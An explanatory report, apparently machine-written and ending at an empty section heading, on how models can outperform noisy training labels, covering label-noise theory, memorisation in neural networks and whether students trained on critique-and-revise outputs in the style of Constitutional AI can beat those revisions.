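# Learning from noisy labels: how a student model can outperform its teacher, and whether this holds for self-revised training data

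## The question, the terms and the critique-and-revise procedure

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from examples that pair an input, such as a photograph or a question, with a target output. Training adjusts the program until its outputs come close to the targets. In practice many targets are wrong. In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues reported that eye specialists grading retinal photographs for diabetic damage agreed with one another 55.4% of the time. A specialist who graded the same photograph again later gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. A program trained on such grades can still be more accurate than the grades it learned from.

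If 800 of 1,000 items are labelled correctly, a program that reproduces every label gets 800 items right. A perfect program would contradict 200 labels, and the training procedure, which can only compare answers with labels, would score it as 20% wrong. A program that corrects 150 of the wrong labels but gets 30 of the correctly labelled items wrong would disagree with 180 labels and get 920 items right. To be more accurate than its labels, a program must therefore disagree with some of them, and it must correct more errors than it introduces. If it disagreed with 180 labels chosen at random, it would get about 144 correctly labelled items wrong and correct at most about 36 errors, leaving it with at most about 692 correct answers.

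Guan and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after changing each label, with a fixed probability, to one of the nine wrong digits. They changed the labels only once, before training, so each image kept the same label throughout. The network misclassified 1.01% of new images when trained on clean labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even with 80% wrong, "7" was the most common label on pictures of sevens, appearing on about 20% of them, while each wrong digit appeared on about 9%. The result depends on the errors being random and unrelated to what is in the picture.

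Several methods for training language models raise the same question about written text. A model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, and developers then train a model on the rewrites, some of which are still bad. It is much less clear than with digits whether the trained model can write better answers than the rewrites, because the errors come from a model closely related to the one being trained.

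### Terms

A *label* is the target output attached to a training input. It may be a class ("the digit 7"), a preference between two answers, or a whole written answer. The *teacher* is whatever produced the labels, which may be a person, a rule, another model, or the same model given extra instructions. The *student* is the model trained on the teacher's labels. A *pseudolabel* is a model's prediction used in training as if it were a correct label.

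*Training error* is the share of training labels that the student fails to reproduce, and it counts wrong labels as correct. *Test error* is the share of new inputs on which the student gives a wrong answer. The two measure the same kind of failure only if the training labels are correct. Training directly reduces only the student's disagreement with the teacher, and *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) bases its whole analysis on how that disagreement relates to the student's disagreement with the truth.

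Modern language models are trained in stages. *Pretraining* teaches a model to predict text across a very large and varied collection. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, and the labels discussed here are nearly always used at this stage. Correctness has to be defined more loosely for written answers than for digits, since a question may have many good answers. For written answers, "80% correct" means that 80% of them meet some stated standard.

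### Where an improvement can come from

The standard objection comes from information theory. Suppose the student depends on the truth only through its labels. By the data-processing inequality, it can then hold no more information about the truth than the labels do:

I(truth; student) ≤ I(truth; labels)

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model trained on its own output cannot create information it did not already have. But the inequality is less limiting than it seems. An accuracy of 80% describes individual labels, and a thousand such labels may together be enough to determine a simple rule completely. A student's improvement can come from averaging over many examples, from structure in the unlabelled inputs, from what it learned in pretraining, and from extra context or computation used to make the labels.

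Guan and colleagues calculated how much information noisy labels carry. A correct digit label carries about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like the bit), while a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.044. By this calculation, 60,000 of the noisy labels should be worth about 1,148 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct ones gave a similar test error. The network therefore combined the small amount of information in each noisy label and created none of its own. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) gives the usual explanation of how this happens during training, which goes back to Rolnick and colleagues. Within a batch of examples, the adjustments from random wrong labels tend to cancel, and those from correct labels add up.

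**Structure in the inputs.** Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude rule that labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any review containing "horrible" as negative. The rule mislabels a complaint that uses "incredible" to describe slow service. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words, reach zero training error and repeat every mistake. A student that uses a representation that places texts of similar meaning close together does better than the rule, because the mislabelled complaint is surrounded by complaints that the rule labelled correctly. To reproduce the mistake, this student would have to mislabel the neighbouring complaints too.

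That example already depends on pretraining, which supplied the representation. Pretraining also explains most of *weak-to-strong generalization*, where a stronger student outperforms the weaker teacher that labelled its data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) concede that a strong model might simply learn to imitate its weak supervisor, errors included, "since that is what we would naively train it to do." They expect more than imitation because a model that can write complicated code should already represent whether the code does what the user wanted. The labels then only need to indicate which part of the student's knowledge the task calls for, and faulty labels may be good enough for that.

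A teacher may have more context or computation available than the student will. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) starts from the observation that a language model usually answers better when it can see feedback on an earlier attempt, and that training can preserve the gain once the feedback is gone. In the paper's experiment, the feedback came from a larger model that could see the reference solution, so it contained outside information. A model that criticises itself gets no outside information beyond the instructions people wrote for it, so the rest of its advantage has to come from extra computation. Huang and colleagues argue that this can still help, since models are often better at judging an answer than at producing one. A model can generate fifty answers and keep the one it rates highest, and training on the kept answers teaches it to produce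 similar answers without the search.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can produce structure that a learner could not otherwise have used. In Shannon's theory, a deterministic calculation can never reveal anything new, but the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which real learners lack. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules of the game and no human data. They propose a measure, *epiplexity*, of the structure that a learner with bounded computation can extract from a dataset, and they note that a high value does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task. AlphaZero is also a favourable case for the argument because the rules of the game determined who had won, whereas a model revising its own prose has no comparable check on the result.

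### Critique-and-revise, step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, gave the procedure its best-known form in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers. Their method has a supervised stage, followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The supervised stage works as follows.

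1. **Prompt.** The developers take a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 of them, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest.
2. **Draft.** A model that earlier training on human feedback had made helpful, but not harmless, answers the prompt. The draft is often harmful.
3. **Critique.** The developers' program draws one of 16 written principles at random and adds its critique request to the conversation. One principle concerns advice that might encourage illegal activity, another whether the answer suits young children. The same model then writes a critique of its draft.
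4. **Revision.** A matching request tells the model to rewrite the answer. Critique and revision then repeat with a newly drawn principle, until each prompt has four revisions.
5. **Fine-tuning.** The developers join the original prompt to a revision, leave out the draft, the critique and the principle, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the resulting pairs. Bai and colleagues used the revisions from every round. To preserve helpfulness they mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful model, two for each of 135,296 harmless prompts.

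The label here is the revision. The teacher is the helpful model together with its instructions, while the student sees only the prompt. The student also differs from the teacher because it starts from a pretrained model that has not been trained on human feedback.

The procedure is still in use, with changes. In *Reflect* (2026), Bell, Zhang and colleagues show the model all the principles before it drafts, have it score its draft from 1 to 5 on each, and ask for a revision only if a score falls below 3. They adopted the threshold partly because a needless revision can damage a good answer. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique is a short list of required changes, and the reviser may make only those changes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) drops the critique. A model answers with the principles in view, a filter removes answers that break them, and the remaining answers are used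 for fine-tuning without the principles. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, distinguishes methods that discard the critique before training from methods that keep it as part of the student's input. This report concerns only methods that discard it.

An invented example shows the kind of label this procedure can produce. A user asks how to get rid of mould in a bathroom, and the draft recommends mixing bleach with vinegar for extra strength. The critique correctly warns that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas, but it also wrongly claims that nobody should ever use bleach indoors. The revision tells the user to scrub with vinegar, open a window, never combine the two products, and keep bleach out of the house. It is clearly better than the draft, which could have put someone in hospital, but the advice to keep bleach out of the house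 is a new error.

Bai and colleagues saw much the same in real samples. The critiques from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. In one sample, about stealing from a grocery shop, the model criticised its answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although the answer had said so. The next revision repeated that theft is illegal and still advised firmly against it. Another test partly explains why bad critiques do so little damage. When large models revised their drafts without a critique, the revisions scored almost as well as those made with one. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the instruction to rewrite under a principle rather than from the content of the critique.

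Their scores also show that whether a revision is better depends on the standard used. A separate model, trained on human preferences, rated each successive revision as more harmless but less helpful. A model also cannot catch some of its own mistakes. Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction degrades when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and self-criticism cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Such mistakes are systematic errors, which recur on a recognisable kind of input, and a student can learn them as it learns any other pattern.

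### Better than the drafts, or better than the revisions

People who say that a model "improved itself" by this procedure may mean that the student answers better than the model that wrote the drafts, or that its answers are better than the revisions it learned from.

Suppose 50% of the drafts and 80% of the revisions meet the chosen principle. A student that copied the revisions exactly, including their faults, would meet the principle 80% of the time. It would beat the drafts by 30 percentage points without correcting any labels, because the teacher had already made the improvement using the principle and some extra computation. To beat the revisions, the student would have to exceed 80%, which means giving good answers to the kinds of prompt that the teacher answered badly even after critique.

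For the supervised stage, Bai and colleagues compared the student with the helpful model that wrote the drafts. Crowdworkers found the student more harmless but less helpful. To compare the student with the revisions instead, one would run the teacher through the full procedure on new prompts, have the student answer the same prompts directly, and give both sets of answers to a judge that had no part in making the labels. The judge's independence matters because a judge that shared the teacher's mistakes would mark them as correct and mark the student's departures from them as errors.

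Label-noise theory, self-training theory and the work on weak-to-strong generalization are mostly about students that outperform the labels they were trained on. In critique-and-revise, the revisions serve as the labels, so this research is relevant to whether the student can outperform the revisions.

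## Which kinds of label error leave the right answer recoverable

Label-noise theory, the oldest of the three bodies of work, starts from an assumption about how the labels went wrong. The assumption matters because two sets of labels with equally many errors can differ completely in what a student can learn from them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, sort the usual assumptions by what the chance of an error may depend on. In that order, from easy to hard, with errors that involve no chance added at the end, they are:

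- *Random classification noise.* Every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, whatever the input and its true class. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed this model in 1988. A clerk who copies out correct labels and now and then hits the wrong key makes errors of roughly this kind.
- *Class-conditional noise.* The chance of an error depends on the true class and on nothing else. A screening programme might miss 40% of sick patients and never raise a false alarm.
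- *Input-dependent noise with a bounded rate.* The chance of an error varies from input to input, so blurred photographs may get more wrong labels than sharp ones, but it stays below a ceiling that is itself below one half. Theorists call this Massart noise. Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec studied a closely related condition in 2006: at every input, one class must be likelier than the other by at least a fixed margin.
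- *Errors that are a fixed function of the input.* The rule that labels every review containing "incredible" as positive will mislabel the same complaint every time.

### Two classes and random flips

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x truly belongs to class 1. Some inputs are ambiguous, so η(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Now flip each label with probability ρ. An input carries the label 1 either because it belongs to class 1 and kept its label, or because it belongs to class 0 and lost it:

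P(label is 1 | x) = (1−ρ)·η(x) + ρ·(1−η(x)) = (1−2ρ)·η(x) + ρ

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label is 1 | x) − ½ = (1−2ρ)·(η(x) − ½)

The best possible classifier chooses class 1 whenever η(x) is above ½. If ρ is below ½, the factor 1−2ρ is positive, so the noisy probability is on the same side of ½ as the true one. With ρ = 0.3, an input with a 90% chance of belonging to class 1 gets that label 66% of the time, and an input with a 20% chance gets it 38% of the time. A student that learned the noisy probabilities exactly and always chose the more likely label would make the same decisions as a student trained on clean labels.

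A classifier with true error R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of ρ + (1−2ρ)R. Measuring error against the noisy labels therefore multiplies differences in error rate by 1−2ρ, including a classifier's *excess error*, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest possible. At ρ = 0.3, a student that is 2 percentage points worse than the best classifier at predicting the noisy labels is 5 points worse at predicting the true ones.

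The student also needs more data. Noise multiplies the gap between the classes by 1−2ρ but barely changes the chance fluctuation in an average of n labels, which falls only with the square root of n. At ρ = 0.3, the gap is 0.4 times its former size, so the student needs about 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels. The general factor, 1/(1−2ρ)², is 1.6 at ρ = 0.1, 25 at ρ = 0.4 and 100 at ρ = 0.45. This is a rule of thumb, and a calculation based on information gives 8.4 instead of 6.25, because a label that is wrong 30% of the time carries 0.119 bits about an even two-way choice, while a correct label carries 1 bit. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) derives the squared factor for the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the most similar training examples. Random flips multiply the leading variance term in the classifier's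 error by 1/(1−2ρ)² and leave the leading bias term unchanged.

Even when label errors leave the best classifier unchanged, some training methods fail to find it. In a simulation by Cannings and colleagues, 90% of the inputs belonged to one class and 10% to the other, and the researchers flipped 30% of the labels. The lowest possible error was 7.0%. Nearest neighbours and support vector machines approached that error as the training set grew, but linear discriminant analysis did not, although it suits this problem especially well when the labels are clean. It estimates the size of each class by counting labels, and after these flips the 10% class appears to make up 34% of the data. The resulting decision boundary is parallel to the correct one but shifted, and more data does not correct the shift.

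Cannings and colleagues also proved that some label errors help. An annotator who cannot tell the class of a borderline case, and tends to choose the more likely one, will make mistakes, but the resulting labels show the best decision more clearly than the true classes would.

### Unequal error rates and more than two classes

When the error rate differs between classes, the best classifier for the noisy labels can differ from the best classifier for the true labels. In the screening example, an input is labeled "sick" with probability 0.6·η(x), which exceeds one half only if η(x) is above 0.83. A patient with a 70% chance of being sick is labeled "healthy" 58% of the time, so a student that predicts the likelier label will call such patients healthy. This mistake is limited to uncertain cases, because a patient who is plainly sick still gets the right label 60% of the time.

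With many classes, the true class need only be the most common label, even if it falls far short of a majority. Zhu and colleagues proved that when every input has one unambiguous class, the right answer can be recovered if and only if, at every input, the true class is a more common label than each of the wrong ones. With ten classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong. In their simulation with handwritten digits, the student's accuracy stayed close to its best until the error rate neared 90%, then collapsed.

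Errors that favour one wrong class do much more harm. If 40% of sevens are labelled "7" and 45% are labelled "1", the student learns to call sevens ones. The network described earlier learned to read more than nine digits in ten from labels that were only 20% correct, half as accurate as these. Zhu and colleagues showed that when inputs are ambiguous, only evenly spread errors are safe for every data distribution.

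### Two datasets with 70% correct labels

Suppose we have two collections of 10,000 product reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and 70% of the labels in each collection are correct. In the *random-error* collection, someone flipped each correct label with a probability of 30%. In the *sarcasm* collection, 30% of the reviews are sarcastic, and the teacher took all of these literally but labelled the rest correctly. Suppose also that a student can tell which reviews are sarcastic.

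In the random-error collection, about 70% of the labels are correct for every kind of review the student can distinguish, including sarcastic ones. The ideal student gets every review right and disagrees with 30% of the labels. In the sarcasm collection, a student that takes sarcasm literally agrees with all of the labels but gets only 70% of the reviews right. A student that understood sarcasm would disagree with 30% of the labels. With ten times as many reviews, students trained on the random-error collection would get closer to 100% of reviews right, and students trained on the sarcasm collection would get closer to 70%.

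A developer who tested both students on held-back labels from the same teachers would rank the two in the wrong order, because the perfect student would score about 70% and the student that misreads sarcasm would score 100%.

Real labels usually fall between these extremes, and whether a student can recover the right answer depends on the most common label within each kind of input. If the teacher mislabeled 40% of sarcastic reviews at random, a student could still learn to label all of them correctly, but at 60% it would learn to mislabel them all.

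*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compares the effects of a teacher's labelling errors and random errors on students. The task was to say whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contained cancer. In the main experiment, the teacher was BiomedCLIP, a model trained on captioned biomedical figures, which got 27.2% of the patches wrong. The researchers made a second set of labels by taking the correct ones and flipping 27.2% of them at random. Each student learned from 50,000 labels from one of these sets, plus between 10 and 1,000 correct labels. The researchers scored students by AUC, the chance that a student rates a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Students trained on the randomly flipped labels scored between 0.938 and 0.958. Students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored between 0.841 and 0.854, about the same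 as BiomedCLIP's own 0.84.

On chest X-rays the result was reversed. Each image could show several of 14 findings, most of them rare. If a finding is present in 1% of images, flipping 28.3% of its labels leaves about 7 true positives and 280 false ones in every 1,000 images. A student could recover the truth with enough data, but 5,000 images were too few. BiomedCLIP's crude judgement of "normal" or "abnormal" was more useful, and its students scored about 0.62, against 0.58 to 0.60 for students trained on random errors. The advantage of random errors therefore depends on having enough examples to average them out.

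Language models show a similar contrast. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning three older models on Yelp reviews with 30% of the sentiment labels flipped. All three students were more accurate than their labels, which were 70% correct: Qwen2 reached 81.6%, GPT-2 88.8% and Llama-2 95.1%. With 40% flipped, Qwen2 fell to 57.7%, slightly below the 60% accuracy of its labels, while Llama-2 still reached 85.1%.

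Labels written by a language model left much less room for improvement. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large models mark names and other specific terms in text, then fine-tuned small models on the markings. On all four datasets, the student scored within about 3 points of its teacher on F1, a measure that penalises both missed terms and wrongly marked ones. On the OntoNotes dataset, the teacher scored 66.2 and the student 65.5, while a student trained on correct labels scored 82.0.

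### Whether the teacher's accuracy is a ceiling

Xu and colleagues interpret noisy-label theory to mean that a student trained mainly on a teacher's labels can be no more accurate than the teacher. Their derivation supports this limit only when the teacher's errors are a fixed function of the input. When errors are independent of one another and of the input, extra noisy labels always help, and the student's error approaches the lowest possible. The derivation of the limit also assumes that the student can represent everything the teacher does, including its mistakes, and that it sees an unlimited number of labels. Under these conditions the student becomes a copy of the teacher, so the derivation nearly assumes its conclusion.

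In the tissue experiment, the students did behave like copies of their teacher, BiomedCLIP. The researchers tried six networks, from 8 million to 89 million parameters, with at most 50 correct labels each, and the best scores ranged only from 0.841 to 0.865. When more correct labels were available, adding BiomedCLIP's labels lowered the score. A student trained on 100 correct labels alone scored 0.868, but it scored 0.851 after the researchers added 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's. With 5,000 correct labels, the same addition lowered the score from 0.970 to 0.874.

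The ceiling therefore applies to students that fit the teacher's mistakes. The review classifier that outperformed its keyword rule did not fit the rule's mistakes.

### Losses that tolerate noise and losses that correct for it

A *loss* measures how far the student's prediction is from the label, and training reduces it. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the student gives to the label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, cross-entropy works under random noise without modification, because the student learns the probabilities of the noisy labels and the most likely label is still the right one. The choice of loss matters in practice because real training sets are finite.

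Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss *symmetric* if, for any prediction, its values for all k possible labels add up to the same constant C. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ρ and the errors spread evenly over the k−1 wrong classes. If the average loss on correct labels is L, the average loss on noisy ones is

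(1−ρ)·L + ρ·(C−L)/(k−1) = ρC/(k−1) + (1 − ρk/(k−1))·L

The right-hand side is a constant plus a multiple of L, and the coefficient of L is positive as long as ρ is below (k−1)/k. In that case, the student with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean labels.

Mean absolute error is symmetric and equals 2(1−p), where p is the probability the student gives the label. Cross-entropy is not symmetric and has no upper limit. Suppose a student gives a wrong label a probability of 1 in 10,000. Under cross-entropy, that label contributes a loss of 9.2, as much as 87 correct labels that the student predicts with 90% confidence. Under mean absolute error, it contributes as much as 10 of those correct labels. However, Ghosh and colleagues found that networks train faster with cross-entropy. Researchers are still working on this trade-off, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions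 for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a loss symmetric.

Developers who know the error rates can correct the loss instead. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how to do this for two classes. In the screening example, the label "healthy" keeps its ordinary loss. The label "sick" gets 1.67 times the loss for "sick" minus 0.67 times the loss for "healthy". A patient who really is sick gets the label "sick" 60% of the time and "healthy" 40% of the time, so the average is

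0.6·(1.67·L(sick) − 0.67·L(healthy)) + 0.4·L(healthy) = L(sick)

On average, training proceeds as if every label were correct. Natarajan and colleagues' methods achieved over 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of its labels wrong.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They use a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that an input of class i gets label j. *Backward* correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, as in the screening example. *Forward* correction multiplies the student's predicted probabilities by T to predict the noisy label, then compares that prediction with the given label. Forward correction did better in their experiments. To estimate T without any correct labels, they look for "perfect examples", inputs that certainly belong to a class, and measure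 how often each label occurs for those inputs.

None of these methods works when the teacher makes the same mistake on the same kind of input every time. Ghosh and colleagues extended their guarantee to input-dependent noise, but only if the error rate is below (k−1)/k at every input. Where the teacher is always wrong, the rate is 1. No single matrix T can describe errors that depend on the input. Estimating T from the clearest examples would make the problem worse, because a model teacher probably labels those correctly, and the labels would then appear to need no correction. Xu and colleagues tested four alternatives to the standard loss on photographs of skin lesions. Once the student had at least 50 correct labels, it did better on those alone than with the teacher's labels added, whichever loss they used. With 1,000 correct labels, the student scored 0.854 on those alone and 0.755 with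 the teacher's labels added and the best alternative loss.

When several annotators label the data, a method can estimate how reliable each one is. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) does this while fine-tuning a language model, treating every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. In simulations, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, by 5 points on average, and it still helped when each annotator's errors followed a fixed rule. But it relies on differences in reliability between annotators, and there are none when one model writes all the labels.

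### When ignoring the noise is the best policy

Cannings and colleagues showed that if the label error rate depends only on the input and never exceeds ρ*, with ρ* below ½, a classifier's true excess error is at most its excess error on the noisy labels divided by 1−2ρ*. The result covers Massart noise. A student that predicts the noisy labels well enough will therefore also predict the true labels well, without a special loss function or knowledge of which labels are wrong.

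Zhu and colleagues went further and allowed for inputs where the most common label is wrong. For each input, they take the most probable true class and measure how much more probable it is than each other class, first under the noisy labels and then under the true ones. The *relative signal strength* is the smallest ratio of the noisy difference to the true difference, or zero if the most common label is wrong. For example, suppose the true class is certain and the noisy labels give it probability 0.6 and the other two classes 0.3 and 0.1. The true differences are both 1, so the strength is the smaller noisy difference, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If labels flip at random between two classes with probability ρ, the strength is 1 − 2ρ at every input.

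Let ε be the share of inputs with a signal strength no greater than some value κ. Zhu and colleagues proved that a student trained on n labels as if they were all correct has an excess error, up to constants and logarithms, of at most

ε + (1/κ)·√(V/n)

where V measures how flexible the student is. They also proved that no method that sees only the noisy labels can guarantee much better. For k classes, the worst case always includes an error of (1−1/k)·ε, however large n grows. Ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in this sense, mostly because on the share ε there is nothing to be done. In the sarcasm collection ε is 0.3. Even a method that knew which reviews had untrustworthy labels could only guess at them, and would get 15% of the collection wrong.

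For labels made by people, ε can be surprisingly small. Zhu and colleagues examined a set of everyday photographs in which human annotators had got 40.2% of the labels wrong, and estimated that the most common label was wrong for at most 4% of the images. A linear classifier trained on those labels, with no allowance for noise, was 95.7% accurate when it used image features from DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels. A large network trained from scratch on noisy labels did much worse because it memorised many of the errors.

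### The objection that a model's errors are not noise

The eye specialists' inconsistent grades suggest that human labelling errors involve a good deal of chance, but Lang and colleagues object that a model's errors do not. A classifier or keyword rule gives each input one label, which is right or wrong, so its error rate at any single input is 0 or 1. Such errors cannot be random or class-conditional noise, and an error rate of 1 exceeds the ceiling that Massart noise requires. The general model of input-dependent noise can formally include them, but the share ε then becomes the teacher's own error rate, and the bound of Zhu and colleagues cannot be used to show that a student does better than its teacher. An earlier bound for students of simple rules, which Lang and colleagues examined, is weaker still. It allows a student error of 4α(1−α) for a teacher with error rate α, or 64% for a teacher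 that is wrong 20% of the time.

The objection is weaker for language models that sample their answers. Such a model may revise a prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next, and a student could in principle average out those errors. But averaging would not remove a fault that nine in ten revisions share for some kind of prompt, because the fault is then the regular pattern.

Students do sometimes outperform model teachers, so the classical noise models must be incomplete. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound assumes that the student can represent the best predictor of the noisy labels. When the teacher is a model, that predictor is the teacher itself, including its mistakes. Lang and colleagues drop this assumption. Their theory concerns students that cannot reproduce a teacher's mistakes without also getting similar, correctly labelled inputs wrong, and it relies on a property of the inputs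 called expansion.

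## Why neural networks learn the pattern before the wrong labels

Random errors would not harm a student that learned the probability of each noisy label and always chose the most likely one. But a large neural network can instead store the labels one by one. *Memorisation* here means reproducing a training label without learning anything that applies to other inputs.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks can easily memorise random labels. They randomly labelled every photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A network learned to reproduce all of these labels but classified only 9.8% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels. Memorising the labels required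 no change to the training settings and took only a small multiple of the usual training time. Even with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of discouraging complicated solutions, the ImageNet network reproduced about 90% of the labels.

Guan and colleagues' network, which classified digits well after training on labels that were 80% wrong, very likely had the capacity to memorise those labels too. The usual explanation is the order in which networks learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass over the data. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run, so some examples must fit patterns that a network learns within one pass. With random data, the examples differed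 much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the rest. They also found that well-tuned dropout hinders memorisation of noise without lowering accuracy on real data.

The best-known demonstration of how much noise this tendency can absorb is by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones:

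| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Share of all labels that are right | Best accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 100 | 11% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 18% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 | 17% | 70% (true class among five guesses) |

The ratios understate the share of correct labels because some random labels are right by chance. The number of labels known to be correct also never fell. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 at 50 to 1.

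### How correct labels outweigh wrong ones

At each small step of training, the training program computes the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each of the network's parameters would change the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. With cross-entropy, each example pushes the network's score for a class by y − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class, and y is 1 if the label names the class and 0 otherwise.

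Suppose a network trains on 100 similar photographs of cats, 60 labeled "cat" and 40 labeled "dog", and starts by giving "cat" a probability of 0.5 for each. Each correct label pushes the score for "cat" up by 0.5 and each wrong one pushes it down by 0.5, for a total of 30 up and 20 down. Because the photographs are similar, a change that raises the score on one raises it on all, including the 40 with wrong labels. The probability climbs until it reaches 0.6, where the upward pushes (60 × 0.4) equal the downward ones (40 × 0.6). The network then calls all 100 photographs cats, which makes it more accurate than its labels.

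Learning would end there if the network could only treat the photographs alike. But each photograph has distinctive details, and a network with enough parameters can use them to raise the score on one photograph while lowering it on another. Each mislabelled photograph now contributes a larger gradient than each correctly labelled one, 0.6 against 0.4. As the network fits the correct labels more closely, their gradients shrink towards zero, so most of the remaining gradient comes from the wrong labels and the network memorises them.

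*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that even a linear classifier learns the pattern first and memorises the wrong labels later, so this order is not peculiar to deep networks. In the proof, the inputs form two tight clusters in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples, and a share Δ of the labels is set by coin toss. Up to some step T, the gradient points largely towards the correct boundary, and accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their true labels, rises. During the same period, correctly labelled examples contribute less and less to the gradient, while mislabelled ones contribute more. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

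Rolnick and colleagues tested whether random label errors cancel out within a batch. Errors should cancel more completely in larger batches, and larger batches did make their networks more robust to label noise. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their exact average effect. Accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased, because the noise shortened the gradient without changing its direction.

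### When to stop training

*Early stopping* means ending training before memorisation begins, usually when accuracy on held-back examples peaks. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports this timing for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. After five passes over data with 40% of the labels corrupted, the network predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training examples. With 80% corrupted, the figure was 82.8%. Accuracy on new examples peaked between the third and sixth pass, and memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth. After 200 passes, the network had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels.

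Transformers, the networks behind language models, can also learn the pattern before the wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong sums. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for almost all the additions with wrong sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong digits from its training data instead. Even then, the correct digit was detectable in a middle layer for about half of these additions, before the final layer replaced it with the memorised one.

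The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects how long the early phase lasts. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, T is at least proportional to the inverse of the learning rate, so halving the rate at least doubles the number of steps the theorem guarantees. Rolnick and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as noise rises. They reasoned that noise leaves fewer useful examples in each batch, and smaller batches need smaller steps.

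Liu and colleagues also devised an alternative to stopping training early. They keep a running record of the network's earlier predictions and add a term to the loss that rewards agreement with it. This term maintains the influence of correctly labelled examples and counteracts that of mislabelled ones, so training can continue without the network memorising the wrong labels.

Networks usually learn the pattern first, but not always. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), using the whole training set in every step. From the outset, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones, as did a network trained the same way on MNIST. Liu and Lu suggest that under this kind of training, each mislabelled example can push the network harder than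 a correctly labelled one. The arithmetic networks had still learned the rule, because even with 80% of the labels wrong, keeping only the dominant frequency in each unit's weights gave nearly perfect accuracy on new sums.

Stopping early is not always best. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that, in experiments with random labels on photographs of cats and dogs, some deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorised all the random labels. A network can apparently memorise a wrong label in a way that affects its predictions on few other inputs.

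### Wrong labels in language model fine-tuning

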